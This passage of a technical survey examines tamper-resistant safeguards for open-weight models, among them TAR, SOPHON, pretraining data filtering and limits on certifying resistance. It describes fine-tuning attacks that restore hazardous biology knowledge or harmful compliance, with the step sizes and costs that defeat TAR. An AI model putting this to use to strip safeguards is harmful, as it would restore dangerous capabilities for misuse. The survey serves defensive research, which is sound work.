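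where $\theta$ is the weights to be released, $a(\theta)$ the weights after imitation attack $a$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ the collection of imitation attacks. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low when the model does harmless work well, $L_{\text{block}}$ is low when the attacked copy does harmful work badly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An ordinary safeguard would use $L_{\text{block}}(\theta)$, which scores the model before anyone has attacked it.

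Step 4 is the most computationally demanding. The copy's final weights depend on the original weights through a chain of $K$ updates, and following that chain exactly takes a great deal of memory and computation. A common shortcut treats the attack as adding a fixed displacement to the weights, so the change that would degrade the copy can be applied directly to the original. Deng and colleagues used this shortcut and note that it may make the method less accurate.

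The technique comes from meta-learning, which developers normally use to find starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. Here the developer wants starting weights that make one task slow to learn.

### The first system

Henderson and colleagues built the first such system for a language model in 2022 and called it meta-learned adversarial censoring. They wanted BERT-Tiny to identify a person's profession from a short biography, but to be no help to anyone training it to identify the person's gender.

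The harmful task was too easy at first. After training on ten biographies, a network with random weights could identify the subject's gender with over 90% accuracy, so pretraining gave an attacker almost no advantage. The researchers made the task harder by replacing every pronoun with "they" or "their".

A two-answer classifier that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because its owner can swap the answers. To avoid counting consistently wrong answers as a successful defence, the inner loop corrected the copy's answers as well as it could before scoring them. It also learned the imitation attacker's step size, so the attacker improved along with the defence.

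To test the protected model, the researchers gave an attacker 50 attempts at fine-tuning, with an automated search for the best settings, and repeated the search six times. However many examples it was given, the model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a network with random weights. It still learned to identify professions from a few examples, and did so better than ordinary BERT-Tiny, though it had the advantage of having been trained on that task in the outer loop.

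An older method that removes information from the weights without simulating any fine-tuning made no visible difference to the attacker's results. Sixteen simulated updates brought those results close to the random network's, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 updates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the inner loop of simulated fine-tuning matters, and that simulating a short attack can protect against a longer one.

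### SOPHON and the from-scratch baseline

SOPHON (2024) applied the idea to image classifiers of up to 53.9 million parameters and to a diffusion model. To make the copy do worse, Deng and colleagues minimised $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the copy gives to the right answer. This loss flattens out as $p$ approaches zero, which keeps the outer loop stable. Maximising the usual training loss, $-\log p$, would also push $p$ towards zero, but that loss has no maximum and its slope gets steeper as the copy gets worse, so the outer loop would never settle.

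The main experiment tested how well a classifier trained on ten kinds of object resisted learning CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 scores 10%. Each simulated attack lasted 50 updates and each real one 5,000, or 20 passes through the data. Accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four optimisers.

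| Optimiser | Trained from scratch, 20 passes | Original model, 20 passes | Protected model, 20 passes | Protected model, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | not reported |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

After 20 passes, all four did worse than a network trained from scratch, but after 50, two of them had overtaken it. Deng and colleagues put the gain at 10 to 13 percentage points, for about ten times the effort.

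Whether SOPHON met the from-scratch criterion depends on the accuracy the attacker wants. Training the same network from scratch reached 60% in roughly five to ten passes, while the protected model needed more than 20. Of these two, only the protected model reached 75%. But an attacker starting from scratch can choose a different network. In the same paper, a much smaller network, VGG, reached 75.0% from scratch in ten passes and 78.8% in 20, matching the protected model's best average after 50. If $S$ is the minimum over all networks, as it should be, starting from the protected weights did not clearly reduce the training needed on average.

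However, the averages understate what an attacker could achieve by repeating the attack and keeping the best run. At the largest step size tested, five repeats averaged 39.2% after 20 passes, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points, so some runs must have scored far above the average. At the smallest step sizes, the protected model scored about 1%, well below chance. A model can be wrong that reliably only if it can still tell the classes apart, so SOPHON had not erased the knowledge. Henderson and colleagues had guarded against this kind of false success.

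SOPHON also worked on the diffusion model, at least against the one kind of fine-tuning tested. After 20 passes through a set of celebrity faces, the protected model's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

### TAR

Neither method transferred well to large language models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) adapted both to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model trained with the SOPHON adaptation scored 27.2% on general-knowledge questions where guessing gives 25%. The one trained with the censoring adaptation scored 49.1% on those questions, but attacks raised its score on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, from 31.2% to 50.6%. Both adaptations were baselines for a competing method, and the original developers might have got better results.

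The competing method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It begins with an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. That safeguard alone gave little protection, since attacks brought the biology score back to 61.6% on average. TAR then runs 750 rounds of the outer loop against simulated attacks of 64 updates each. To save computation, it treats points along one simulated attack as the results of shorter attacks.

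Tamirisa and colleagues found that the choice of $L_{\text{block}}$ mattered a great deal. When they maximised the copy's error, it rose sharply for the first few simulated updates and then fell, so the attacker only had to keep training. Maximising entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over every token in its vocabulary, worked better and kept the attacker's error high throughout the simulation.

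Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biology safeguard, most of them 500 updates long. The table compares TAR with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP.

| Model | General knowledge before attack | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

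The results for chemistry and computer security were similar, averaging 27.1% and 28.6% after attack. No earlier method had come close to this on a language model of that size. However, the method lowered general knowledge scores by 7.5 to 12.6 points, depending on the subject removed.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal. After harmful fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Before fine-tuning, attempts succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%).

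The average over attacks can also conceal a serious weakness. One kind of attack raised an earlier version of TAR to 58.7% on WMDP-Bio, while the average over all 26 attacks was 44.9%. Adding a 64-update imitation of that attack to the training reduced the score under it to 29.7%. Developers can evidently fix such a weakness once someone finds it, but only before release. The training objective has the same problem as the average, because it is an expectation over imitation attacks, while $A$ depends on the successful attack that needs the least computation.

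### What later tests found

The first serious challenge to TAR came from Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Tamirisa and colleagues, this paper showed that TAR's resistance to a 1,000-update attack changed when the attacker merely shuffled the training examples. They traced the problem to a software library that had been overriding their random seeds. As a result, the orders used in their tests were a subset of those used to train the defence, which made the tests easier to pass than they looked. With this corrected, resistance was consistent for 500 updates and varied from run to run after that.

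Qi and colleagues also found that prompts could draw out knowledge that TAR was supposed to have suppressed. This happened because the dataset meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained hazardous material. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the dataset and retrained the models, which removed the weakness. The figures above come from the corrected version.

*TamperBench* (2026) tested refusal, where TAR was weaker. For each attack on each model, it searched 40 combinations of settings for the one that produced the most harmful answers while lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Under the worst attack, the published TAR model scored about 0.76 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama. *TamperBench* also trained three models with TAR. Average harmfulness under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to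 0.79 in one and did not improve in the other two.

They then tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 updates and only 2% harmful data. Another implementation of TAR, with settings tuned for this attack, cut harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-tuned Llama. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or more. One would expect this if the method mainly protects against attacks about as long as those simulated in training.

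The benchmark also showed much more damage to the published model than Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. Before any attack, the model scored about 18% on the test of general ability, compared with 45% for the undefended Llama. Eight points of the gap came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The limit on lost ability was relative to each model's own starting score, so an attack on the TAR model could count as successful even if the model scored only about 16% afterward. Some of the attacked TAR models may have agreed to harmful requests without being able to help much.

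*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured models every 100 updates during attacks of 500 updates. It scored each model by multiplying its error rate on WMDP-Bio by its accuracy on general tests, then averaging the product over the attack. TAR came last of eleven models, most of which had no special defence. Its error rate on WMDP-Bio averaged 91.7%, whereas guessing would give 75%, and its general accuracy averaged 14.4%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the model often failed to give a valid answer.

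Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps the hazardous score low under attack, general knowledge collapses too. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's abilities is the attacker's responsibility. But the collapse is also a risk for honest users, who have to keep hazardous text out of their training data to avoid it. Fine-tuning on economics raised the TAR model's score in that subject from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose by only two points. But economics is far from biology, so the result is weak evidence about whether a vaccine laboratory could adapt the model.

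The strongest evidence against TAR as a barrier to relearning is the learning-rate sweep by Rosati and colleagues, in the paper that introduced their own defence, SpecDef. TAR withstood the attack only at the smallest of the five learning rates. At the other four, the attack took 66 to 126 updates to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 10 to 30 for the undefended Llama and 23 to 40 for a model protected by RMU. So TAR made the attack roughly three to seven times as long as with no defence, and two to three times as long as with RMU. Part of the difference from the undefended model is because that model started at 48%, closer to the 60% threshold. Data filtering resisted the attack for longer than TAR at both learning rates where the two can be compared.

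Step size alone cannot explain why Tamirisa and colleagues saw so much more resistance, because they had tested values both above and below the largest one in the sweep. The difference may be due to the training text or the version of Llama, since the sweep used Llama 3.1. In either case, a defence that had held against nearly all of 26 attacks failed against an ordinary one.

### What a failed attack proves

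Since $A$ is a minimum, a failed attack rules out only that attack, with those settings and that amount of compute. Even if a hundred attacks fail, another may succeed with little compute. Experiments can therefore establish only an upper bound on $A$, which each new successful attack either lowers or leaves unchanged.

The ceiling for TAR is very low. Suppose that each update takes about as much compute as in the largest attack by O'Brien and colleagues, which used 34 chip-hours for 10,000 updates. Then 66 updates would take about a quarter of a chip-hour and cost between $0.40 and $1.20. All five runs of the sweep, including the one that failed, would cost $5 to $16. O'Brien and colleagues used 15,632 chip-hours to pretrain their slightly smaller models. If that figure stands in for $S$, the removal ratio is at most about 1 in 5,400 for the full sweep, and 1 in 70,000 for an attacker who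 already knows the best step size.

Failed attacks still provide some evidence that a defence works. Cryptographers trust their standard ciphers largely because many capable people have tried to break them for decades and failed. TAR's history is much shorter, and outside testers found problems within months. A defence's developers are also badly placed to supply this kind of evidence, because they tend to train against the attacks they can think of. Tamirisa and colleagues say that some of their test attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. Resisting those attacks is a sign of progress, but it matters more whether TAR can resist attacks that nobody has tried yet.

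### Why the image result does not carry over

SOPHON is the only one of the three systems whose developers compared the computation needed for fine-tuning with that needed for training from scratch, and the result favored SOPHON. But training from scratch took very little computation. An image classifier with random weights reached about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in five passes through the data, or 1,250 updates. To match that, SOPHON's protection had to last 25 times as long as the 50-update attacks simulated during its training.

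For a language model, $S$ includes learning language. The 550 billion tokens of pretraining used by O'Brien and colleagues amount to about 18 million updates of the size used in their largest attack. A defence trained against simulated attacks of 64 updates would have to hold for about 280,000 times that length. After its corrections, TAR was consistent for about eight times the length of its simulated attacks, in tests against attacks its developers chose.

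Pretraining also matters far more to someone attacking a language model than to someone attacking an image classifier, because a language model without it can't write a sentence. In the SOPHON experiments, pretraining raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 63% to between 85% and 90%, so an attacker who discarded it lost accuracy but still had a working classifier.

TAR's developers assumed that the attacker would not spend a significant fraction of the pretraining cost, and gave 500 updates as an example of a reasonable limit. They did not try to raise $A$ as far as $S$. Rosati and colleagues proposed the same kind of budget standard for immunisation, and a defence could meet it with a removal ratio far below 1.

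Longer rehearsals might close some of the gap. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the imitation attack from 8 to 64 updates and found that longer ones gave longer-lasting resistance, so a developer can buy some protection with computation. The price looks prohibitive, however. Suppose that resistance always lasts about eight times as long as the rehearsal. To hold out for the equivalent of a full pretraining run, each rehearsal would have to be about an eighth as long as pretraining. At 750 rehearsals, the defence would cost as much as 96 pretraining runs:

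$$750 \times \frac{64}{500} \times S = 96\,S$$

Nobody has measured whether resistance grows in proportion to the length of the simulated attacks beyond 64 updates, and a method that needed fewer or shorter simulations would use less compute. But even a developer who ran all the simulations would protect the model only against attacks that resemble them.

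## Leaving harmful knowledge out of training

TAR is meant to keep an attacker from reaching knowledge that is still in the weights. Filtering the training data keeps that knowledge out of the weights from the start, so the attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than recover what it had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models to test this, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

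### What the attacker still has to pay for

The same argument shows why filtering falls far short of the from-scratch cost, $S$. Let $G$ be the cost of a general education, meaning pretraining on everything harmless, and $K$ the cost of teaching the harmful subject to a model that already has one. With the filtered weights, an attacker pays about $K$. Without them, the attacker pays for both, so

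$$\frac{A}{S} \approx \frac{K}{G+K}$$

A filter can withhold only $K$, because honest users need everything in $G$.

The amount of text a filter removes puts a rough ceiling on $K$, because at worst the attacker has to train the model on all of it. The strictest filter that O'Brien and colleagues used removed 8.42% of the documents from the 500-billion-token main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a 50-billion-token final stage. If those documents were of average length and late training works as well as early training, training on all 47 billion removed tokens would take about a twelfth of the compute used for pretraining. Their least strict filter removed 0.94% and 2.02% of documents from the two stages, which lowers the ceiling to about a hundredth. Both ceilings are probably far too high, because much of what a crude filter removes is harmless and an attacker can skip it.

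A filter would have to remove most of the corpus to bring the ratio near 1, and a model trained on the remainder would no longer be a general model. A more precise filter, which removes only the dangerous pages, is better for honest users but moves the ratio further from 1 because the attacker has less to put back.

Computing may not be the attacker's largest expense. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to become the main constraint. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that a harmful dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Someone starting from scratch needs the same data, so its price belongs in both $A$ and $S$. If the data cost $50,000, and pretraining a model of this size costs about $25,000 in computing, the removal ratio would be about two-thirds. For a model that costs $10 million to pretrain,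 the ratio would be 0.005.

The ratio of two-thirds is less impressive than it looks. It is high because the model was cheap, and the $50,000 cost is a barrier only until someone shares the dataset. The price is also uncertain. The papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and part of the $200,000 went to writing test questions that an attacker may not need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results of training on it.

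### The Deep Ignorance models

The main pretraining corpus had 410 million documents, too many for people or a model to read carefully, so O'Brien and colleagues filtered it in two stages. For the first stage, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, and after checks they had a blocklist of 6,178 terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The blocklist is broad and includes families of dangerous viruses, but also "memory B cells" and a common liquid for growing cells in the laboratory.

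In the second stage, a small classifier screened the flagged documents and put those it classified as harmless back into the training data. The developers had trained it on 198,184 labelled examples, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles so that it would recognise the subject in other forms. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

They tried several combinations. The "strong" filter discarded every flagged document. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage of pretraining but used the classifier in the final stage. The table compares the results. Random guessing would score 25% in all three columns.

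| Model | Hazardous biology, choosing among options | Hazardous biology, options not shown | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On a test where the models could not compare the answer options, filtering reduced their scores to about chance, with little or no loss of general knowledge. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on that test. To save money, the developers stopped training once that model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so the filters had fairly little knowledge to keep out. A more capable model might infer more of the subject from the biology that remains, and these experiments can't rule that out.

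The 10,000-update attack consisted of two passes through 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice updating all the weights and twice updating a small set of added weights. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, failed much sooner than filtering did.

The filtered models also still lacked the hazardous knowledge after the same amount of fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking. This may matter more in practice than resistance to attackers. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents won't bring out hazardous knowledge by accident, because the model never learned it.

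Training models on deliberate falsehoods brought no overall benefit. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and added the altered papers to the final stage of training. The resulting models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material under attack, but their scores on hazardous biology often went up. The researchers suspect that even the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

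As described earlier, a filtered model can answer from a document in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking made it resist doing so. No combination of safeguards held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning updates is not very many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run a few thousand more for little extra money.

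### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead, which produced the 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine described earlier. Filtering whole documents slowed their largest models only about 30-fold. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not in more distant subjects.

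Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which follows from how error falls with computation. Suppose the unfiltered model's error on medical text falls as $C^{-b}$ and the filtered model's as $C^{-b'}$, where $b'$ is smaller because the filtered model learns about medicine only indirectly. The slowdown then grows as

$$C^{\,1-b'/b}$$

If $b'$ were half of $b$, a hundred times more computation would multiply the slowdown by ten. But a larger slowdown doesn't mean that an attack takes more computation relative to pretraining, because larger models also catch up faster.

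Two other methods also aim to produce a released model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. In one, knowledge localisation, which Shilov and colleagues proposed in 2025, text labelled as hazardous updates only a reserved part of the network, and the developer deletes that part before release. This is meant to tolerate labelling mistakes, since unlabelled hazardous text may still mostly update the reserved part. Even if this removes all the hazardous knowledge, the attacker has no more to teach the model than after perfect filtering, so the ceiling on $K$ still applies.

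Distillation after unlearning starts with a finished model. The developer first suppresses the unwanted ability, then trains another network to copy the model's outputs. Knowledge that the first model has but no longer shows should not reach the copy. O'Brien and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues (2025) achieved robust suppression with distillation, in copies of up to 500 million parameters and against attacks of up to 500 updates. The method requires a good deal of extra training, which raises the production cost, $P$, without increasing $S$.

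### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied filtering to a far larger model and a different kind of ability when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model builds on Kimi K3, which has nearly three trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also trained a version with that material left in. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

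The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Most of the improvement evidently came from training that Moonshot had no reason to remove. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and a model that good at programming can work out a lot about how to break software.

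In the removal ratio, $K$ is small here because $G$ already includes most of the skill. An attacker who undid the cuts completely would gain 9.5 points on this test, but the model already solves four tasks in five without that work. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count, so about half of what the cuts removed was available elsewhere. The cuts may also have applied only to the training added on top of Kimi K3, in which case anything Kimi K3 had already learned about attacks would have stayed in the weights.

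Filtering works better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model gets precise facts from a small number of documents, while general tendencies need no precise knowledge. Hacking falls between the two, since the details of a particular flaw are facts but the habit of reading code for mistakes is part of programming.

### Zero information and one update

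Rosati and colleagues proved in October 2026 that a developer cannot calculate how long an attack on a model must take only from how much harmful information the model contains.

Their measure is mutual information, which describes how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another. For quantities $X$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability of seeing $x$ and $y$ together. Let $X$ be the toss of a fair coin and $Y$ someone's report of it. If the report is always right, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it is right three times out of four, it is about 0.19 bits. If the report has nothing to do with the toss, then $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y)$, every logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information.

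Rosati and colleagues apply this in two ways. For filtering, they ask how much the released weights reveal about the harmful dataset. The amount is zero if the developer excludes the whole dataset and it was drawn independently of the rest of the data. The model may still have learned much of the subject from harmless text. For unlearning, they ask how much the model's internal representation of a question reveals about the correct answer. Zero is a much stronger condition here, because no method could then recover the answer from the representation.

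A model can satisfy both conditions and still be easy to retrain. Suppose its input $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the harmful task is to return $x$ unchanged, and the model computes $ax$, where $a$ is a single weight. If the developer releases the model with $a = 0$, its output is always 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. If the developer also trained the model's other weights on harmless data and never touched $a$, the weights reveal nothing about the harmful data either.

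Now the attacker trains $a$. The error on an example is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Because $x^2 = 1$, it is the same for both inputs:

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ax - x)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

At $a = 0$ the error is $\tfrac12$ and its slope is $a - 1 = -1$. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the step size. With a step size of 1, the new weight is

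$$a = 0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1$$

and the error is 0. The attack is complete after one update.

A certificate based on mutual information would have to give the same guarantee to every model with the same value. One model with a value of zero recovers in a single update, so the guarantee at zero cannot exceed one update, which offers no real protection. This model is not a realistic language model, but one exception is enough to refute a universal rule. The rule fails here because the input already contained everything the task needed and the model lacked only the final connection. General pretraining prepares real models in much the same way.

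An experiment with BERT-Tiny, the small language model from the earlier relearning test, suggests how much that preparation helps. A pretrained copy that the developers had not trained on news stories took about 75 updates to learn to tell world news from business news. A copy that had learned the distinction and then had it removed took about 252, and a network with random weights had still not learned it after 1,000. Leaving the task out of training therefore gave less protection than removing it afterward. The comparison is rough, because the copy not trained on news was also much worse at sorting the other news stories.

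Mutual information can also stay the same while recovery time changes. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and a harmful example with the answer $+1$ or $-1$ moves it a tenth of the way there, to $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. Each later harmless example shrinks the weight by a tenth. After 50 of them, the weight is about 0.0005 from zero, and the model behaves as if it had never seen the harmful example. But the weight's sign still reveals the answer, so it contains the full bit of information. Relearning the answer with the same step size, until half the squared error falls to 0.1, takes eight updates from this point. If the harmful example came last, the weight contains the same information but relearning takes seven updates. The difference is small in this toy case, but in tests on a language model with 160 million parameters, Rosati and colleagues likewise found that relearning tended to be faster when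 the target material had come later in training.

### The same function at a different speed

Mutual information also stays the same when someone converts the weights into an equivalent set that learns at a different speed. The one-weight model shows how the speed can change. Suppose it computes $s\,a\,x$ instead of $ax$, where $s$ is a fixed number. At $a = 0$ the output is 0 whatever $s$ is, so all versions behave identically on release. When the attacker trains $a$ with step size $\eta$, the first update changes the product $sa$ from 0 to

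$$\eta\, s^2$$

With $s = 1$ and $\eta = 1$, one update completes the task as before. With $s = 0.1$, the first update covers only a hundredth of the distance, and covering 90% of it takes about 230 updates. An attacker can still finish in one update by raising the step size $\eta$ to 100, so someone who saw only the slow result could wrongly conclude that the model was resistant.

Rosati and colleagues built a version of this on top of a real language model that sorted news stories. Copies with different values of $s$ gave identical outputs on release. At a fixed step size, the copy with $s = 1$ typically reached 70% accuracy after one update, the copy with $s = 0.03$ after 136 and the copy with $s = 0.02$ after 306. No copy with $s$ at or below 0.015 reached 70% within 500 updates. Adjusting the step size to suit $s$ would remove these differences.

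The conversions described earlier rely on the same effect. They sped up the filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues and slowed the unfiltered one. The attack trained each model on 1,172 questions from WMDP-Bio, in 293 updates of four questions each. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
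|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Speeding up the filtered model raised its score on the training questions from 58.5% to 69.3%, which closed a gap of about ten points. Slowing the unfiltered model so that it took 225 updates instead of 125 reversed the ranking.

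Rosati and colleagues conclude at one point that the resistance O'Brien's group measured is simply an artefact of how the weights describe the model. Their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. They sped up only the filtered model, but if attackers can choose the fastest description, a fair comparison needs the fastest version of both models. The unfiltered one might then have done better again. A gap of six points also remained on the 100 held-back questions. Six questions could be chance, but the gap could equally be knowledge that the filtered model still lacked. The attack was also short and used plain gradient descent. The mathematics of these conversions is exact for that method, but other optimisers need their own analysis.

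In their discussion they put it more carefully, calling the result "a limit on standalone certification, not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". Filtering may well slow an attack by leaving the model further from the harmful ability or harder to move towards it. Guaranteeing that it does would require showing a limit on how much progress any allowed attack can make per update, not just measuring what the model contains on release.

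### Ten thousand updates or 126

In an earlier paper from February 2026, Rosati and colleagues attacked the strongly filtered model without any conversion and reported that it passed their threshold after about 126 updates. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that it withstood 10,000 updates, but the two attacks had little in common, so both results can be right.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues, February 2026 |
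|---|---|---|
| Training material | 24,453 papers on hazardous biology | 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, with answers |
| Material per update | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Step size | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Test | 868 questions that are hard to guess, and a version without options | 255 held-back questions from the full test |
| Sign of success | Scores followed during the attack, with the unfiltered model for comparison | More than 60% correct |

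Step size explains part of the difference. At $10^{-5}$ the filtered model was still at 47.6% after 510 updates, while at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ it reached 61.8% after 126. The 10,000-update attack used a step size between these two and might have done better with a larger one. Results from a single step size are weak evidence about the least compute an attack needs.

The training material probably matters more. The model saw 756 questions (126 updates of six), less than one pass through the set. It seems unlikely to have learned a missing branch of biology from so few, especially since the test used different questions. It may have learned how WMDP-Bio questions work. A model that correctly answered every question answerable from the options alone would need only 44% on the rest to score 61.8% overall. The unfiltered model, as released, scored 43% on the rest.

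General practice at multiple-choice tests doesn't explain the jump. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items from other subjects, its score on the harder biology questions rose by only about two points. The model in the February attack learned something more specific to WMDP-Bio, perhaps the style of the wrong answers or facts that several questions share.

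The 60% threshold also makes the results harder to interpret. The unfiltered model, which never lost the knowledge, scored 52.8% on the full test as released, so an attacker has to do more than restore the missing knowledge to reach 60%. In the October experiment, the unfiltered model needed nearly as many updates as the filtered one, although it had no safeguard to remove. Most of those updates must have gone into learning to do well on the test. Because having the knowledge made so little difference, the test is a poor measure of how long it takes to restore it.

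The attack with papers is closer to what a real attacker would do, because someone who could write a thousand good questions with answers would already know the subject. That makes it better evidence about filtering, although it covers only four runs at one step size. The 126-update result is more useful as a warning about benchmarks. A developer who reports a recovery time on WMDP-Bio needs to run the same attack on an unprotected model and count only the extra updates that the safeguard adds as resistance.

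## Slowing the attacker's optimisation

Two models with identical outputs can learn at different speeds, as the conversions of the filtered and unfiltered models showed. This makes resistance hard to measure, but a developer could also use it by releasing the version of the weights that is slowest to train. Converting the weights takes seconds, and there is an established theory of how the shape of the error affects how long training takes.

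### Steep directions and small steps

Gradient descent changes each weight by the slope of the error times a step size. The slope changes as the weights move, and curvature measures how quickly. In a sharply curved direction, a long step overshoots the lowest point and can leave the error higher than before.

Take a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the error

$$E(a,b) = \tfrac12\left(100a^2 + b^2\right)$$

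The error is lowest at $a = b = 0$. Its slope is $100a$ in the $a$ direction and $b$ in the $b$ direction, so an update with step size $\eta$ turns $a$ into $(1-100\eta)a$ and $b$ into $(1-\eta)b$. If both weights start at 1 and $\eta$ is 0.03, $a$ goes to $-2$, $4$, $-8$ and so on, and training diverges, as it does for any step size above 0.02. At 0.01, $a$ reaches zero in one update, but $b$ shrinks by only 1% per update and takes 230 updates to fall to 0.1. If the 100 were 10,000, the step size would have to be a hundred times smaller and $b$ would take 23,025 updates, even though the slope in its direction is unchanged.

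Training is slow when one direction is much steeper than another and the weights have to travel along the shallow one. High curvature alone doesn't slow it. If the curvature were 100 in both directions, a step size of 0.01 would reach the minimum in one update. The same is true if $b$ starts at zero, because the weights then only have to move in the steep direction.

The smoothness constant $L$ is the most that the slope can change per unit of distance:

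$$\lVert \nabla E(\theta) - \nabla E(\theta') \rVert \le L\,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

Here $\nabla E(\theta)$ is the slope at weights $\theta$. In the example, $L$ is 100. Gradient descent can diverge at step sizes above $2/L$, and most analyses assume a step size of $1/L$.

### What the bounds guarantee

Rosati and colleagues based their February 2026 work on convergence rates on two textbook results. Let $d$ be the distance from the released weights to the point where training ends. For any smooth error, the number of updates $k$ that gradient descent needs to bring the slope down to $\varepsilon$ is, as they state it,

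$$k \ge \frac{L^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The other result covers convex errors, which are shaped like a single bowl, and a faster method devised by Yurii Nesterov, which carries some momentum from one update to the next. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error, it needs

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2Ld^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

The table applies both formulas to the two-weight example, for the point where $b$ has fallen to 0.1.

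| Steepest curvature, $L$ | Gradient descent, actual updates | First formula | Nesterov formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 | 2 million | 282 |
| 10,000 | 23,025 | 20 billion | 2,828 |

The formulas give a number of updates, $k$, that is enough for the attacker, because the proofs show that the slope or error must be small after that many. Although the formulas are written as minimums for $k$, they don't rule out success with fewer updates. In the example, 230 updates are enough, while the first formula gives 2 million.

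The squared $L$ in the first formula also overstates the effect of curvature. The derivation first gives $2L\,\Delta/\varepsilon^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the starting error and the lowest error. It then replaces $\Delta$ with its largest possible value, $\tfrac12 L d^2$, which introduces the second factor of $L$. A defence that does not change the model's outputs keeps the starting error the same. If the lowest error also stays the same, the sufficient number of updates grows in proportion to $L$.

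Mathematicians have proved that no method using only gradients can improve on the rate of Nesterov's method for every convex problem. This lower bound is set by the hardest convex problems, however, and an attacker's problem may be much easier.

### SpecDef

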